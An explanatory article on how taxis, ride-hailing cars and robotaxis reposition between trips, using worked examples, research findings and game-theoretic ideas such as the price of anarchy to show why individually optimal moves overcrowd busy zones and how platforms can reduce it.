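# Why individually optimal vehicle repositioning overcrowds busy places, and how it can be prevented

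## What is vehicle repositioning, and when does it crowd?

Vehicle repositioning is the movement of an empty taxi, ride-hailing car or robotaxi (a driverless taxi) to another place in expectation of a future passenger. Transport researchers also call it rebalancing. It is needed because passengers and empty vehicles are rarely in the same places at the same time. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, give commuting as an example. In the morning, requests come from residential districts, but the cars that served the earlier ones have ended up among the offices. In the evening, the pattern reverses. As *Idle vehicle repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing* (2020) explains, a car that stays in a quiet district rarely receives a request, because customers accept only a limited wait for a pick-up and the car cannot reach most of them in time.

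Moving to a busier place is therefore sensible for one vehicle. But if every empty vehicle heads for the place where a single vehicle would earn most, many will stand idle there while passengers elsewhere go without a ride.

### From request to fare

A ride-hailing platform, such as Uber, Lyft or the Chinese company DiDi, connects passengers with drivers through an app. A passenger sends a request with a pick-up point and a destination. The platform sets the fare, finds an idle vehicle (one that is available and has no trip yet) and keeps a commission. Drivers are usually independent, keeping the rest of the fare and paying their own driving costs.

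Matching is the choice of which idle vehicle serves which request. The obvious rule is to give each passenger the closest free car immediately, and Uber began that way. Uber's public page *Matching riders with drivers* shows the drawback with two passengers. Under the closest-car rule, one waits 2 minutes and the other 9, for a total of 11. If the platform waits a few seconds and compares the possible pairings as a batch, it can find one in which each passenger waits 4 minutes, for a total of 8. But matching can only use the cars that are already nearby. Repositioning changes which cars are nearby by moving idle ones before requests arrive.

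*Real-world Ride-hailing Vehicle Repositioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at DiDi that considers each idle vehicle for a trip about every two seconds, but for repositioning only about every 100 seconds. A vehicle that is already repositioning can still receive a trip.

Platforms and researchers divide a city's map into zones to count the requests and idle vehicles in each. Many use hexagons because a hexagon's centre is equally far from the centres of all its neighbours. In the DiDi system, a basic move takes a car to one of the six neighbouring zones or leaves it where it is. Wang and Fielbaum divide Manhattan into 29 hexagons. A zone's supply-demand gap is the difference between its idle vehicles and its requests. If one subtracts requests from vehicles, a positive gap means spare cars and a negative gap means waiting passengers.

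Fares vary by zone as well. A surge price is a temporarily higher fare in a zone where requests exceed nearby vehicles. According to Uber, it starts automatically, leads some riders to put off their trip and attracts more drivers. Drivers see surges on a heat map, a map in their app that colours zones by demand, price or expected earnings. On Uber's map, light orange marks a small surge and dark red a large one, according to the company's *How surge pricing works*. In some US cities, Uber added grey shading for forecast earnings in the next hour. The forecast combines the previous four weeks' data with current conditions, according to Uber's *Earnings Heatmap* (2022). The company adds that the forecast is no guarantee and that surge can change quickly, so a driver who heads for a dark area is not assured of a fare there.

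### The empty drive

A ride-hailing car drives without a passenger when it is waiting for a request, repositioning or heading to a pick-up. *Where ridehail drivers go between trips* (Millard-Ball, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares a range of American estimates and puts the share of distance driven without a passenger at about 40%. It also examines what drivers do while they search for a request, using location data on 5.3 million Uber and Lyft trips in San Francisco from late 2016. Leaving out very short searches, drivers spent 63% of the time between trips repositioning, 23% cruising around the same area and 14% parked.

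The 63% figure is somewhat uncertain because Millard-Ball and colleagues could not observe what drivers intended. They first identified parked cars and cars that circled or doubled back, then counted everything else as repositioning. Even if the true figure were much smaller, choosing where to go next would be a large part of a driver's working day.

Robotaxis still drive many miles without passengers. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed the reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, must file with California's regulator. The cars drove some 86 million miles between August 2023 and December 2025, with a passenger on board for only about 54% of them. The cars' average wait between trips had fallen to roughly 18 minutes by the end of that period. These figures don't prove that the cars were in the wrong places, because some cars must drive back empty if a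 city's passengers all travel the same way in the morning.

### Who decides where an empty car goes

A self-employed driver decides alone whether to park, cruise or leave for another district, using experience and the heat map. These drivers compete with one another. *Wise Goose Chase* (2025) describes them as independent contractors who each try to secure a request as quickly as possible. A platform that wants them elsewhere has to offer them an incentive to move. Lyft, for instance, pays extra to drivers who enter its Bonus Zones. In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) note that Lyft's positioning system generates new incentives every two minutes and stress that drivers' response remains voluntary.

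Some drivers follow an app's advice about where to go. In DiDi's trials, a message card on the driver's phone showed a destination and an arrival time, and navigation started once the driver accepted. The algorithm picks the place but the driver can refuse, so the result depends on compliance, the degree to which drivers follow the platform's recommendations.

A company that owns its fleet, or runs it without drivers, can reposition vehicles without having to persuade anyone. In 2026, empty Waymo cars began to park at all hours on residential streets in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. Waymo said that its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). After complaints, it agreed to stop the practice there, according to a city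 council member. Wang and Fielbaum observe that almost all research on rebalancing assumes that vehicles go where the platform sends them. That assumption fits Waymo's fleet much better than it fits self-employed drivers.

### What counts as crowding

Crowding means that a zone has more vehicles than its requests can use while requests elsewhere go unserved. In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta filmed empty Waymos driving in, turning round and leaving, one after another. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* counts more than a dozen cars in the videos, and a resident in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) put the traffic at 50 cars between six and seven one morning. Waymo called it a matter of routing and did not explain the cause. The reports don't show that this was crowding, because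 neither mentions passengers elsewhere who missed a ride as a result. Xu and colleagues describe a pattern that does fit the definition, in which some zones have too many requests while drivers sit idle in zones nearby.

A small invented city makes this exact. It has 100 idle vehicles and two zones.

| | Requests | Fare per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 60 | $20 |
| Zone B | 30 | $15 |

Driving between the zones costs nothing, each vehicle can serve one request, and all vehicles in a zone have an equal chance of a trip. If a zone has *r* requests and *n* vehicles, that chance is *r*/*n*, or 1 if there are at least as many requests as vehicles.

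At best, this example city can serve all 90 requests. That takes at least 60 vehicles in A and at least 30 in B, so any split with 60 to 70 vehicles in A and the rest in B works. Fares then total 60 × $20 + 30 × $15 = $1,650. Ten vehicles stay empty under any of these splits because there are ten more vehicles than requests. With 70 vehicles in A, all ten spare vehicles are there, but A is not crowded in the sense used here because everyone in B who requests a ride gets one. If one more vehicle moved from B to A, a passenger in B would be left without a ride.

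In real zones, unlike in the example city, a free car and a waiting passenger may fail to meet in time. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes this friction when calculating the chance that an empty vehicle receives an order on a given stretch of road. As in the example city, the chance falls as more empty vehicles use the road, but it can also be lower than the simple ratio of passengers to empty vehicles. In one of the paper's formulas, with the friction parameter set to 1, a road with equal flows of passengers and empty vehicles gives each vehicle a 63% chance of an order, whereas in the example city an order would be certain. We should therefore expect some idle cars and lost passengers even when the vehicles are well placed.

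### Why ten vehicles are easier to advise than a thousand

Jiao and colleagues wanted their system to raise drivers' income, and they recognized that the problem changes with the number of drivers it guides. They write that for a fleet covering a whole city, decisions about individual vehicles must not cause larger-scale problems, such as "repositioning too many idle vehicles to a single high-demand spot".

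A repositioning algorithm estimates what a car will earn from each possible destination and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Two cars in the same place at the same time therefore get the same recommendation. This hardly matters when the algorithm guides only a handful of cars among hundreds, because two guided cars are seldom in the same place at once and one more arrival barely changes the prospects at the destination. In a large guided fleet, many cars get the same recommendation, and their arrival lowers earnings at the destination below the estimate. For example, if a busy spot has 50 more requests than vehicles, ten extra cars will all find passengers, but if a thousand follow the same recommendation, 950 of them will not.

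A test with ten cars can correctly show that a recommendation raises income without showing what happens when everyone receives it. *Learn to Earn* (2020) criticizes earlier recommendation systems for ignoring how drivers affect one another, which could send too many cars to some locations when many drivers used the systems at once. The paper mentions fleets of up to 10,000 drivers in a single city. Even a company that owns all its cars, such as a fleet of a thousand robotaxis, can crowd them just as badly if its software picks each car's destination as though that car were alone.

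### A herd and a wasteful equilibrium

Drivers sometimes overcrowd a place because they don't take one another into account, but they can overcrowd it even when they do. Two ideas from economics explain why.

An externality is an effect of one driver's move on the earnings or service of others, which that driver does not bear. If an eleventh vehicle enters a zone with ten requests and ten vehicles, the zone still produces ten trips. Each vehicle now has a ten-in-eleven chance of getting one, so the newcomer can expect about 91% of a fare, all of which the other ten would otherwise have earned. If the newcomer also left a passenger behind in another zone, that passenger loses a ride. A driver who thinks only of their own income ignores these losses when deciding whether to move.

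An equilibrium is a distribution of vehicles in which no driver can earn more by moving elsewhere while the others stay put. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (2021) uses this definition for ride-hailing drivers who choose among regions. In an equilibrium, the vehicles may still serve fewer passengers than they could, and drivers as a group may earn less than they could.

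Crowding can therefore happen in two ways. In a herd, many drivers head to the same place at once because each ignores that the others are doing so. They expect a fare that the crowd has made unlikely, and some would have done better elsewhere. In a wasteful equilibrium, each driver correctly predicts how many others will come and picks the best place given that, but no driver accounts for the externality, and passengers still go unserved.

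Both kinds of crowding look the same to an observer, with idle cars in the busy zone and people waiting in the quiet one. They differ in whether a driver in the busy zone would gain by leaving while the others stayed. If so, the drivers have misjudged one another, and better information about where the others are going may be enough to reduce the crowding. If not, the crowding can persist even when drivers know everything about one another, until something changes what a trip pays or who chooses the destination.

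## Why does the best move for one vehicle go wrong when many make it?

Too many vehicles can go to a recommended place even when the records behind the recommendation are accurate, because those records show how often a vehicle found a passenger there before anyone advised other vehicles to go.

### Advice for a single taxi

Researchers first built such recommendations for taxi drivers, who found most of their passengers on the street or at a stand. By 2011, taxis in cities such as Beijing, New York and Singapore carried GPS devices that regularly reported their position and whether they had a passenger. In *Where to Find My Next Passenger?*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2011) used 110 days of these reports from 12,000 Beijing taxis to suggest where an empty taxi should go.

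The system estimates the chance of a pick-up on a stretch of road as the share of taxis cruising there, or on similar roads, at that time of day that picked someone up. It does the same for "parking places", where taxis wait, such as stations, hotels and shopping centres. The chance of a pick-up on a whole route is one minus the chance of failing everywhere along it. If a taxi has a 10% chance on each of two streets and a 60% chance at the parking place they lead to, it fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 32%, and so succeeds with probability of about 68%. The system then ranks the parking places, for example by the paid distance a driver can expect per hour, and suggests the best few.

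The 60% in this example already reflects some competition, because taxis that waited in vain count towards the total. But it reflects only the past level of competition, because the calculation doesn't include the number of taxis now on their way to the same stand.

Other systems of the time also served the individual driver. *An Energy Efficient Mobile Recommender System* (2010) recommends a sequence of pick-up points that gives a driver the best chance of finding a passenger. In *Towards Reducing Taxicab Cruising Time Using Spatio-Temporal Profitability Maps*, Powell, Huang and colleagues (2011) used past trips in Shanghai to map where cruising is profitable. *Locating Lucrative Passengers for Taxicab Drivers* (2013) treats the search for a passenger as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance.

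Researchers tested these systems on historical taxi data. Yuan and colleagues held out 40 days of data and compared their recommendations with the places where high-earning drivers had gone. Between 63% and 67% of the recommendations matched, against 60% or 61% for two simpler rules. Powell and colleagues found that drivers' scores on their map rose with the drivers' profits, and *Locating Lucrative Passengers for Taxicab Drivers* reports that drivers who behaved as its model advises earned more than average. These results are decent evidence that the advice resembles what good drivers do, but they don't show how the advice would affect a city, because none of the taxis in the data moved in response to it.

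Yuan and colleagues nevertheless expected their system to ease the imbalance between taxis and passengers somewhat. They wrote that its goal is each driver's profit, not balancing income among drivers.

### How an accurate estimate produces a crowd

DiDi's system for small groups of drivers follows the same principle with more advanced tools. It uses a value function, a learned estimate of what a vehicle will earn from a given place and time onwards. Jiao and colleagues trained it on past trips, and used a month of drivers' records to estimate the chance of receiving a trip. The only inputs are the car's location and the time, so the estimate stays the same even if a hundred other cars set off for the same destination.

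The example city has 100 vehicles, 60 requests at $20 in zone A and 30 requests at $15 in zone B. Suppose that, in the past, 50 vehicles waited in each zone. Every vehicle in A found a passenger, so the value of A estimated from past records is $20. In B, 30 of the 50 did, so the value of B is 60% of $15, or $9. Both values are correct, and a single driver who moves from B to A will earn $20. The next table shows what happens when more drivers in B make the same move at once.

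| Vehicles that move from B to A | Estimated earnings in A | Actual average in A | Actual average in B | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $20.00 | $9.00 | 80 |
| 10 | $20 | $20.00 | $11.25 | 90 |
| 20 | $20 | $17.14 | $15.00 | 90 |
| 40 | $20 | $13.33 | $15.00 | 70 |
| 50 | $20 | $12.00 | none there | 60 |

The first ten drivers who move from B to A are all needed, since A had ten more requests than vehicles. The next ten lower average earnings in A, but no passenger misses a ride because of them. After that, each driver who moves leaves a passenger in B without a ride and adds a surplus vehicle to A.

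When all 100 vehicles are in A, they serve 60 requests and earn $12 on average. Forty of them stand idle while 30 passengers in B get no ride. Any one driver would do better by going to B, where they would be certain to earn $15, so the crowd in A is not an equilibrium. It formed because the estimate for each vehicle ignored the other 99.

The mistake is to assume that the chance of a trip in a zone is fixed. Once a zone in the example city has more vehicles than requests, each new arrival lowers the chance for every vehicle there. With 100 vehicles and 60 requests, the chance is 60%, so the estimate of $20 is two thirds too high. Some researchers included this effect in their models early on. *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations* (2012) also models taxis that choose among zones, where all taxis in a zone are sure of a customer only if customers outnumber them.

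### Chasing the last good zone

The herd may persist even if the system learns from its mistake. Suppose the same 90 requests appear in every round, passengers who find no car give up, and all 100 vehicles are free again when the next round starts. After each round, every driver moves to the zone where a car would have earned the most in that round.

In the first round, all the vehicles are in A and earn an average of $12. A vehicle in B would have earned $15, so they all go to B. They find 30 requests there and earn an average of $4.50, while a vehicle in A would have earned $20. They all return to A, and the cycle repeats. The fleet alternates between serving 60 and 30 requests, an average of 45 out of the 90 it could serve. Drivers earn an average of $8.25 per round, half of the $16.50 they would earn if the vehicles were well spread. They earn less than if they all went to A in every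 round, even though they now respond to fresh evidence.

Longer averages help only a little. Suppose the drivers compare what a car would have earned in each zone over all the rounds so far. Each round the fleet spends in A cuts A's lead over B by $3, because a car earns $12 in A and would have earned $15 in B. Each round in B raises A's lead by $15.50, because a car earns $4.50 in B and would have earned $20 in A. The fleet therefore spends about five rounds in A for each round in B and serves about 55 requests on average. The drivers have accurate averages for both zones, but they are still always in the same zone together.

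The same circularity affects any advice based on where drivers used to go. Haferkamp, Ulmer and Ehmke (2022) point out in *Heatmap-based Decision Support for Repositioning in Ride-Sharing Systems* that showing drivers a heat map changes where they go, which can again leave some areas with too many drivers and others with too few. A platform that retrains its value function on last month's trips could cause the same alternation between A and B, but more slowly.

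### Four causes

Vehicles crowd into the same places because they follow identical rules, decide at the same time, use old information, and take time to arrive. Each of these four causes has a different remedy, and removing one often achieves little while the others remain.

Vehicles that follow the same rule and use the same estimate all make the same move. In a DiDi simulation with 1,600 guided vehicles, choosing destinations partly at random raised hourly income by about 10% compared with always choosing the one with the highest value. Rotation is a simpler way to vary the choices. *Backward Path Growth for Efficient Mobile Sequential Recommendation* (2013) suggests computing a good route from each of several pick-up points and assigning the routes in turn, so that the first taxi to ask gets route 1, the second gets route 2, and the list repeats when it runs out. In the example city, rotating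 between the zones would send 50 vehicles to each and serve 80 requests, compared with 60 when they all go to A. It would still leave 20 vehicles idle in B and ten passengers without a ride in A, because the split doesn't depend on how many requests each zone has.

Giving taxis different routes may not keep them apart. *Collective Mobile Sequential Recommendation* (2019) examines giving each of several taxis a different route from the list of the best ones. These routes often begin with the same long stretch, so one taxi reaches a pick-up point immediately behind another and has to cruise on. In a simulation with real pick-up records, a method that took competition among drivers into account led to much less cruising.

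But vehicles that share a rule do not always move together. Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, all run by the same AI language model and each trying to maximize its own income. Among drivers who chose in the same zone within the same five minutes, the share making the same move exceeded the share expected from independent choices by only 0.016 to 0.048 over the whole day. The difference depended on the platform's policy and on whether the platform had explained its rules to the drivers. The drivers had different positions and histories, which may be why they usually chose differently.

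The drivers did move in step at certain hours. At four in the morning, when the simulation began, the fleet was badly placed and the cars headed the same way. At eight in the evening, the measure of moving in step reached about 0.2 for drivers who knew the rules and 0.09 for those who did not. Part of the evening rise is an artefact, because the measure compares each hour with the average for the day and drivers move more in the evening. Moving in step need not be harmful, since a zone that is short of ten cars benefits when ten cars go there. Of the four set-ups that Wang and Fielbaum compared, the one where drivers moved in step most also earned the platform the highest profit.

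Decisions count as simultaneous here whenever nobody takes account of the choices just made, even if they are made at different times. Jiao and colleagues mention as an advantage of their small-fleet method that it can process each vehicle's request independently, which makes it easy to run on many computers at once. But this also means that a recommendation made now does not depend on the one made a moment ago. If drivers in the example city chose one after another and could see all earlier choices, they would fill A until the falling chance of a trip there made B the better option. The rest would then go to B, which would end the herding. Passengers might still go unserved, because drivers would still ignore the fares they take from one another. If the drivers chose in turn without seeing the earlier choices, each would still see $20 for A and go there.

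Information can be out of date in two ways. A value function learned from months of trips doesn't reflect what is unusual about today, and a count taken ten minutes ago leaves out vehicles that have set off since. The second gap is easy to overlook because even a live count of idle vehicles in a zone excludes those on their way. One policy in Wang and Fielbaum's simulation is reactive. Every ten minutes, the platform counts the requests that each zone has just lost and offers drivers elsewhere money to go there. It plans one driver for each lost request without subtracting drivers already heading to the zone. Wang and Fielbaum suspect that the platform may therefore pay for more drivers than the zone can use, but their results do not show whether it did.

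Fresh information would stop drivers from chasing a shortage that has already ended, but it can't by itself stop them from crowding into the same zone. If all 100 drivers in the example city see an accurate map at the same moment and go to the best zone on it, they still end up together. They would also need to know where the others intend to go. Computer systems that use outdated load reports to assign jobs to servers have a similar problem.

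Conditions can change while a vehicle is driving to a new zone. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, the reactive policy paid drivers to go to zones where many requests had been lost during the evening peak, but few new requests were appearing there by the time they arrived. This delay can waste a drive even if only one vehicle makes it, so the problem is distinct from herding, but it also allows a herd to grow unnoticed. If a drive takes ten minutes and the system reviews idle vehicles every 100 seconds, as DiDi's does, it can make six rounds of recommendations before the first vehicle is counted as having arrived.

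Sending every vehicle to the same place would do almost no harm if vehicles could travel instantly. Suppose that all 100 vehicles go to A and 60 of them find passengers. The other 40 could then move straight to B, where 30 would find passengers, and the city would serve all 90 requests. In reality, the passengers in B have given up by the time the surplus vehicles arrive.

### When a driver can safely ignore the others

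The single-vehicle estimate is accurate as long as the advised vehicles barely change the chance of a trip at their destination. In the table above, it is exactly right for the first ten movers, a tenth of the fleet. It is 17% too high with 20 movers, 50% too high with 40, and 67% too high with 50. The error is zero while A has spare requests, then rises with every arrival.

As the number of guided vehicles grows, they also share a zone, and so receive the same advice, far more often. If each vehicle is equally likely to be in any of 100 zones, any two have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the same one. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, of which an average of 0.45 share a zone. A thousand vehicles form 499,500 pairs, of which about 5,000 share a zone. Making the fleet 100 times larger therefore produces about 11,000 times as many pairs in the same zone. This is why Jiao and colleagues reserve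 their single-driver method for a small percentage of a city's drivers.

However, even a small share of a city's vehicles can overcrowd a place if they all converge on it. Five per cent of a city's drivers could be far too many for one railway station. *Learn to Earn* starts from the premise that drivers can act independently most of the time and need to coordinate only in particular districts and at peak periods such as the rush hour. Its algorithm gives all drivers in a zone the same recommendation unless doing so would result in too many or too few vehicles. The paper predicts that, without coordination, every driver in New York would head for Manhattan in the morning because demand there is extremely high. The algorithm keeps some of them in the outer boroughs to pick up commuters there.

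*Learn to Earn* also tested how the benefit of advice changes as more drivers receive it. In a simulation based on New York taxi trips, some drivers followed the algorithm, while the others, when idle, sometimes returned out of habit to one of 15 popular zones, usually a nearby one. As the share of advised drivers rose, each of them earned less, although they still earned more than the others overall. The algorithm already coordinates drivers, so this decline is not a sign of herding. It happens because even good advice is worth less to a driver when more competitors have it.

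### The criticism of single-driver guidance

Doubts about guiding taxis one by one arose soon after the first systems appeared. Agussurja (2012), in *Toward Large-Scale Agent Guidance in an Urban Taxi Service*, analysed a large set of taxi records and blamed the service's inefficiency on greedy cruising, in which each driver pursues their own best prospects. The paper proposes giving every taxi a guide that accounts for the other drivers, and reports that this improved efficiency significantly.

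Haferkamp and colleagues criticize systems including those of Yuan and colleagues and Powell and colleagues for maximizing one driver's profit without considering how the fleet is distributed. They argue that if all drivers followed these systems' advice, imbalances could grow and total revenue could fall. *Learn to Earn* makes much the same objection.

The critics warn of a risk they have not observed in a city where every taxi used such a system. The example city suggests that they and Yuan and colleagues could both be right, depending on how many drivers use the system. Without advice, the city's taxis serve 80 of the 90 requests. If ten drivers follow the single-driver recommendation, the taxis serve all 90, so the advice eases the imbalance. If every driver follows it, the taxis serve only 60, fewer than without advice.

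## How much is lost when every driver chooses well for themselves?

Suppose each driver in the example city now correctly predicts how many others will go to each zone and picks the zone where they expect to earn more. This ends the herding, but ten passengers still go without a ride.

### The equilibrium of the example city

The city has 100 vehicles, 60 requests at $20 in zone A and 30 requests at $15 in zone B. If *n* vehicles are in A and *n* is at least 60, they collect $1,200 in total, an average of $1,200/*n* each. In B, each vehicle earns $15 as long as there are no more than 30. Drivers have no reason to switch once both zones pay the same, which happens when $1,200/*n* = $15, or *n* = 80. The equilibrium has 80 vehicles in A and 20 in B, and every driver earns $15 on average. A driver who moved from A to B would still earn $15, while one who moved from B to A would earn an average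 of $1,200/81, or $14.81.

| | Vehicles in A | Vehicles in B | Requests served | Total fares | Average per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | 100 | 0 | 60 | $1,200 | $12.00 |
| Equilibrium | 80 | 20 | 80 | $1,500 | $15.00 |
| Best split | 70 | 30 | 90 | $1,650 | $16.50 |

Drivers who anticipate one another recover two thirds of both the rides and the fares lost to herding. They don't recover the last third because each driver compares average earnings, while the fleet's total depends on what one more vehicle adds.

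At the best split, with 70 vehicles in A and 30 in B, drivers earn an average of $17.14 in A and $15 in B. A driver who moves from B to A can expect $1,200/71, or $16.90, a gain of $1.90. But the 60 passengers in A already had cars, so total fares there stay at $1,200. The newcomer's $16.90 comes entirely from the other 70 drivers, and the fleet loses a $15 fare in B. Ten drivers move before moving stops raising a driver's earnings, and the fleet loses $150 in total.

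No driver ends up better off. The ten who moved from B to A still earn $15, as do the 20 who stayed in B. The 70 who started in A now earn $15, down from $17.14.

### When self-interest does no harm

If trips in B also paid $20, about 67 vehicles would go to A and 33 to B. Each driver would earn $18 on average, and all 90 passengers would get a ride. Self-interest alone therefore does not necessarily cause waste. Drivers would still be comparing averages and ignoring the externality, but the ten surplus vehicles would be spread over both zones.

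The fares do not have to be equal. Any fare of at least $17.14 in B would keep 30 vehicles there, because the 70 vehicles in A each earn no more than that. If trips in B paid $12 or less, all 100 vehicles would go to A and earn $12 each, which is the same crowding as in the herd, except that here it is an equilibrium.

The number of vehicles matters as well. The next table keeps the original fares and changes only the size of the fleet.

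| Vehicles | In A at equilibrium | In B at equilibrium | Fares at equilibrium | Highest possible fares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,500 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | $1,350 | $1,650 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | $1,500 | $1,650 | 1.10 |
| 110 | 80 | 30 | $1,650 | $1,650 | 1.00 |

The best a fleet of 60 can do is serve the $20 passengers in A. The next 20 drivers also go to A, where they add nothing to total earnings. Drivers beyond these 80 go to B, and with 110 vehicles everyone gets a ride. The waste is therefore greatest for medium-sized fleets, which are large enough to overcrowd A but too small to serve everyone despite the crowding.

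### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

Game theorists call this kind of situation a congestion game, in which each player picks from shared options and an option's payoff depends on how many players pick it. The options may be roads that slow down as they fill. For drivers looking for passengers, the options are zones or routes, and "congestion" means competition for fares, even if traffic flows freely. Researchers often treat the drivers as a continuous mass, so that no single driver's move noticeably changes anyone's earnings.

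The ratio in the last column of the table compares the best outcome with the equilibrium for one city. The price of anarchy is the highest such ratio across all cities that a model allows. It also depends on the outcome measured. With 100 vehicles, the example city's ratio is 1.10 for fares but 90/80, or 1.125, for passengers served.

In *Informal and Privatized Transit*, Jalota and Tsao (2026) worked out the price of anarchy for services such as minibuses and shared auto-rickshaws. In their model, each driver picks one route for the whole rush hour, fills the vehicle, drops everyone off and returns empty for the next load. Fares are fixed, and all drivers on a route share its profit equally. Riders can wait for a seat, travel earlier or later than they would like, walk, or stay at home. In the simplest version, the number of riders served grows in proportion to the number of drivers until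 everyone has a seat, as in the example city.

For total driver profit, the price of anarchy is 2. Drivers who choose selfishly always earn at least half of what a central planner could achieve for them. The proof sorts routes by whether they have more or fewer drivers at equilibrium than in the best plan:

- Some routes have at least as many drivers as in the plan. More drivers never serve fewer riders, so these routes earn at least as much as they would in the plan. The plan's profit from them therefore can't exceed the total equilibrium profit.
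- The other routes have fewer drivers than in the plan. Adding drivers never raises the profit per driver, so in the plan each driver there earns no more than a driver earns at equilibrium. Even if every driver were on these routes, the plan's profit from them couldn't exceed the total equilibrium profit either.

The plan's profit is the sum of the two parts, so it is at most twice the equilibrium profit.

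An extreme example comes close to this limit. Suppose a city has 100 vehicles, one request for $100 in one zone and 99 requests for $1 in another. If all 100 drivers compete for the $100 fare, each can expect $1, the same as a request in the other zone pays, so no driver gains by leaving. The fleet earns $100. A planner would send one vehicle to the $100 request and 99 to the $1 requests, earning $199.

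That city serves one passenger out of 100, so the loss of service can be far worse than the loss of income. Jalota and Tsao prove that the price of anarchy for riders served is at most one plus the highest profit per rider divided by the lowest. In the extreme city, where the profit equals the fare, this limit is 101 and the actual ratio is 100. In the example city, the limit is 1 + 20/15, or 2.33, and the actual ratio is 1.125. If profits per rider can differ without limit, the ratio has no upper bound.

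To estimate the loss in a real place, Jalota and Tsao fitted the model to Nalasopara in India, where auto-rickshaws link a railway station with residential districts on 18 routes. They took fares and travel times from a local organisation, estimated evening demand at about 90,000 riders from census data, and set operating costs at 80% of fares. For most fleets of up to 1,300 drivers, selfish route choice reduced total profit by 9% to 23% and the number of riders served by 9% to 29%. The loss disappeared with larger fleets, as it does in the example city with 110 vehicles.

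These percentages come from a calculated equilibrium, which nobody has compared with where Nalasopara's drivers actually go. The number of drivers is also uncertain, and the range of 750 to 1,250 was inferred from the incomes that drivers report, which it would roughly reproduce. The results suggest that losses in a realistic network can be well below the worst case and still matter. The rider limit for Nalasopara is 4, while the calculated ratio stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4. Jalota and Tsao show that a suitable mix of tolls and subsidies could remove almost all of the loss.

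Unlike a minibus in this model, which returns to the start of its route, a ride-hailing car ends up wherever its passenger wanted to go. If more passengers leave a district than come back, drivers must decide whether to return empty.

### Waiting too long in a quiet place

Drivers in the example city crowd into the zone with the higher fares, but they can also crowd into the quiet one. *Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers* (Afèche, Liu and Maglaras, 2023) studies two locations with unequal traffic between them, a case motivated by Manhattan taxi data. In May 2016, taxis made almost ten times as many trips in one direction as in the other between some pairs of districts during the morning rush hour. In the evening, the imbalance was about threefold in the opposite direction. These imbalances last a couple of hours, much longer than the typical trip of 10 to 15 minutes, so cars pile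 up at the quiet end.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Every trip takes 15 minutes, and the driver keeps $10 of the fare. Driving for 15 minutes costs $1, with or without a passenger. These are the requests in each 15-minute period:

| From | To the quiet location | To the busy location |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet location | 100 | 100 |
| Busy location | 200 | 100 |

A driver who has just dropped someone off at the quiet location can wait there or return empty to the busy one, where there are more passengers than drivers. If the driver always returns at once, they make an average of 1.5 paid trips from the busy location, including the one that takes them back to the quiet location. They earn 1.5 × $9 − $1 = $12.50 in 37.5 minutes, or $20 an hour.

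A driver who always waits makes an average of two paid trips from the quiet location and then 1.5 from the busy one, with no empty driving. If they wait 21 minutes before each of the two trips from the quiet location, they also earn $20 an hour. So drivers will wait up to 21 minutes in a queue rather than drive for 15 minutes to a place where they would find a passenger immediately. Waiting uses no fuel, and the next passenger may pay for the trip to the busy location.

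The fleet gains nothing from the wait. If one driver left the queue, the drivers behind would still serve the same passengers at the quiet location, and the driver who left could serve another passenger at the busy location. Each driver ignores that leaving would shorten the wait for everyone else.

Afèche and colleagues compare three regimes that give the platform different amounts of control. With 600 cars, the invented numbers produce these results:

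| Regime | Can the platform reject requests? | Who decides on repositioning? | Passengers served per 15 minutes | Cars standing idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal control | No | Drivers | 350 | 250 |
| Admission control | Yes | Drivers | 400 | 200 |
| Centralised control | Yes | Platform | 500 | 0 |

Under centralised control, 500 cars carry passengers and the other 100 drive back empty to the busy location, so everyone gets a ride. Under the other two regimes, the wait at the quiet location is too short to make any driver leave empty. Only the 100 cars with passengers return to the busy location in each period, so only 100 of the 200 passengers who want to leave it get a ride. Under minimal control, the platform also treats all requests at the busy location alike, so it loses half of the local trips there. Admission control lets it accept all 100 local requests, since those trips don't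 take cars away.

When drivers decide for themselves, serving all 500 passengers takes 880 cars, compared with 600 under centralised control. Most of the extra cars only make the queue long enough for some drivers to leave it. Afèche and colleagues found a similar gap in a three-location network, where serving all demand took a fleet of 24 units instead of 15.

Better information would not help, because drivers in the model already know the average waits and the likely destinations at both locations, and these do not change during the period. They stay because it is in their own interest.

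### Rejecting passengers to move drivers

A platform may also gain by using admission control to turn passengers away at the quiet location, even while cars stand idle there. With fewer trips on offer, drivers have less reason to wait, so more of them leave to serve passengers at the busy location.

Rejecting some requests at the quiet location can increase the total number of passengers served when driving is expensive, because drivers are then especially reluctant to return empty. Suppose that driving costs $3 per 15 minutes instead of $1 and the fleet has 800 cars. If the platform accepts every request at the quiet location, it can serve about 411 passengers per period. If it rejects 80 of the 100 passengers who want to go from the quiet location to the busy one, it can serve 420, because 89 more passengers at the busy location get a ride.

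In this example, the improvement lowers drivers' hourly profit from about $14.20 to $12, because they spend more time driving empty, which costs money, and less time in the queue, which doesn't. Afèche and colleagues prove that rejecting passengers can be the platform's best policy even when it lowers drivers' profits and makes some of them stop working. This policy is best only when the pool of drivers is medium-sized and the busy location doesn't have too many local trips. A larger imbalance between the two directions also favours it.

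### How large the gains from control could be

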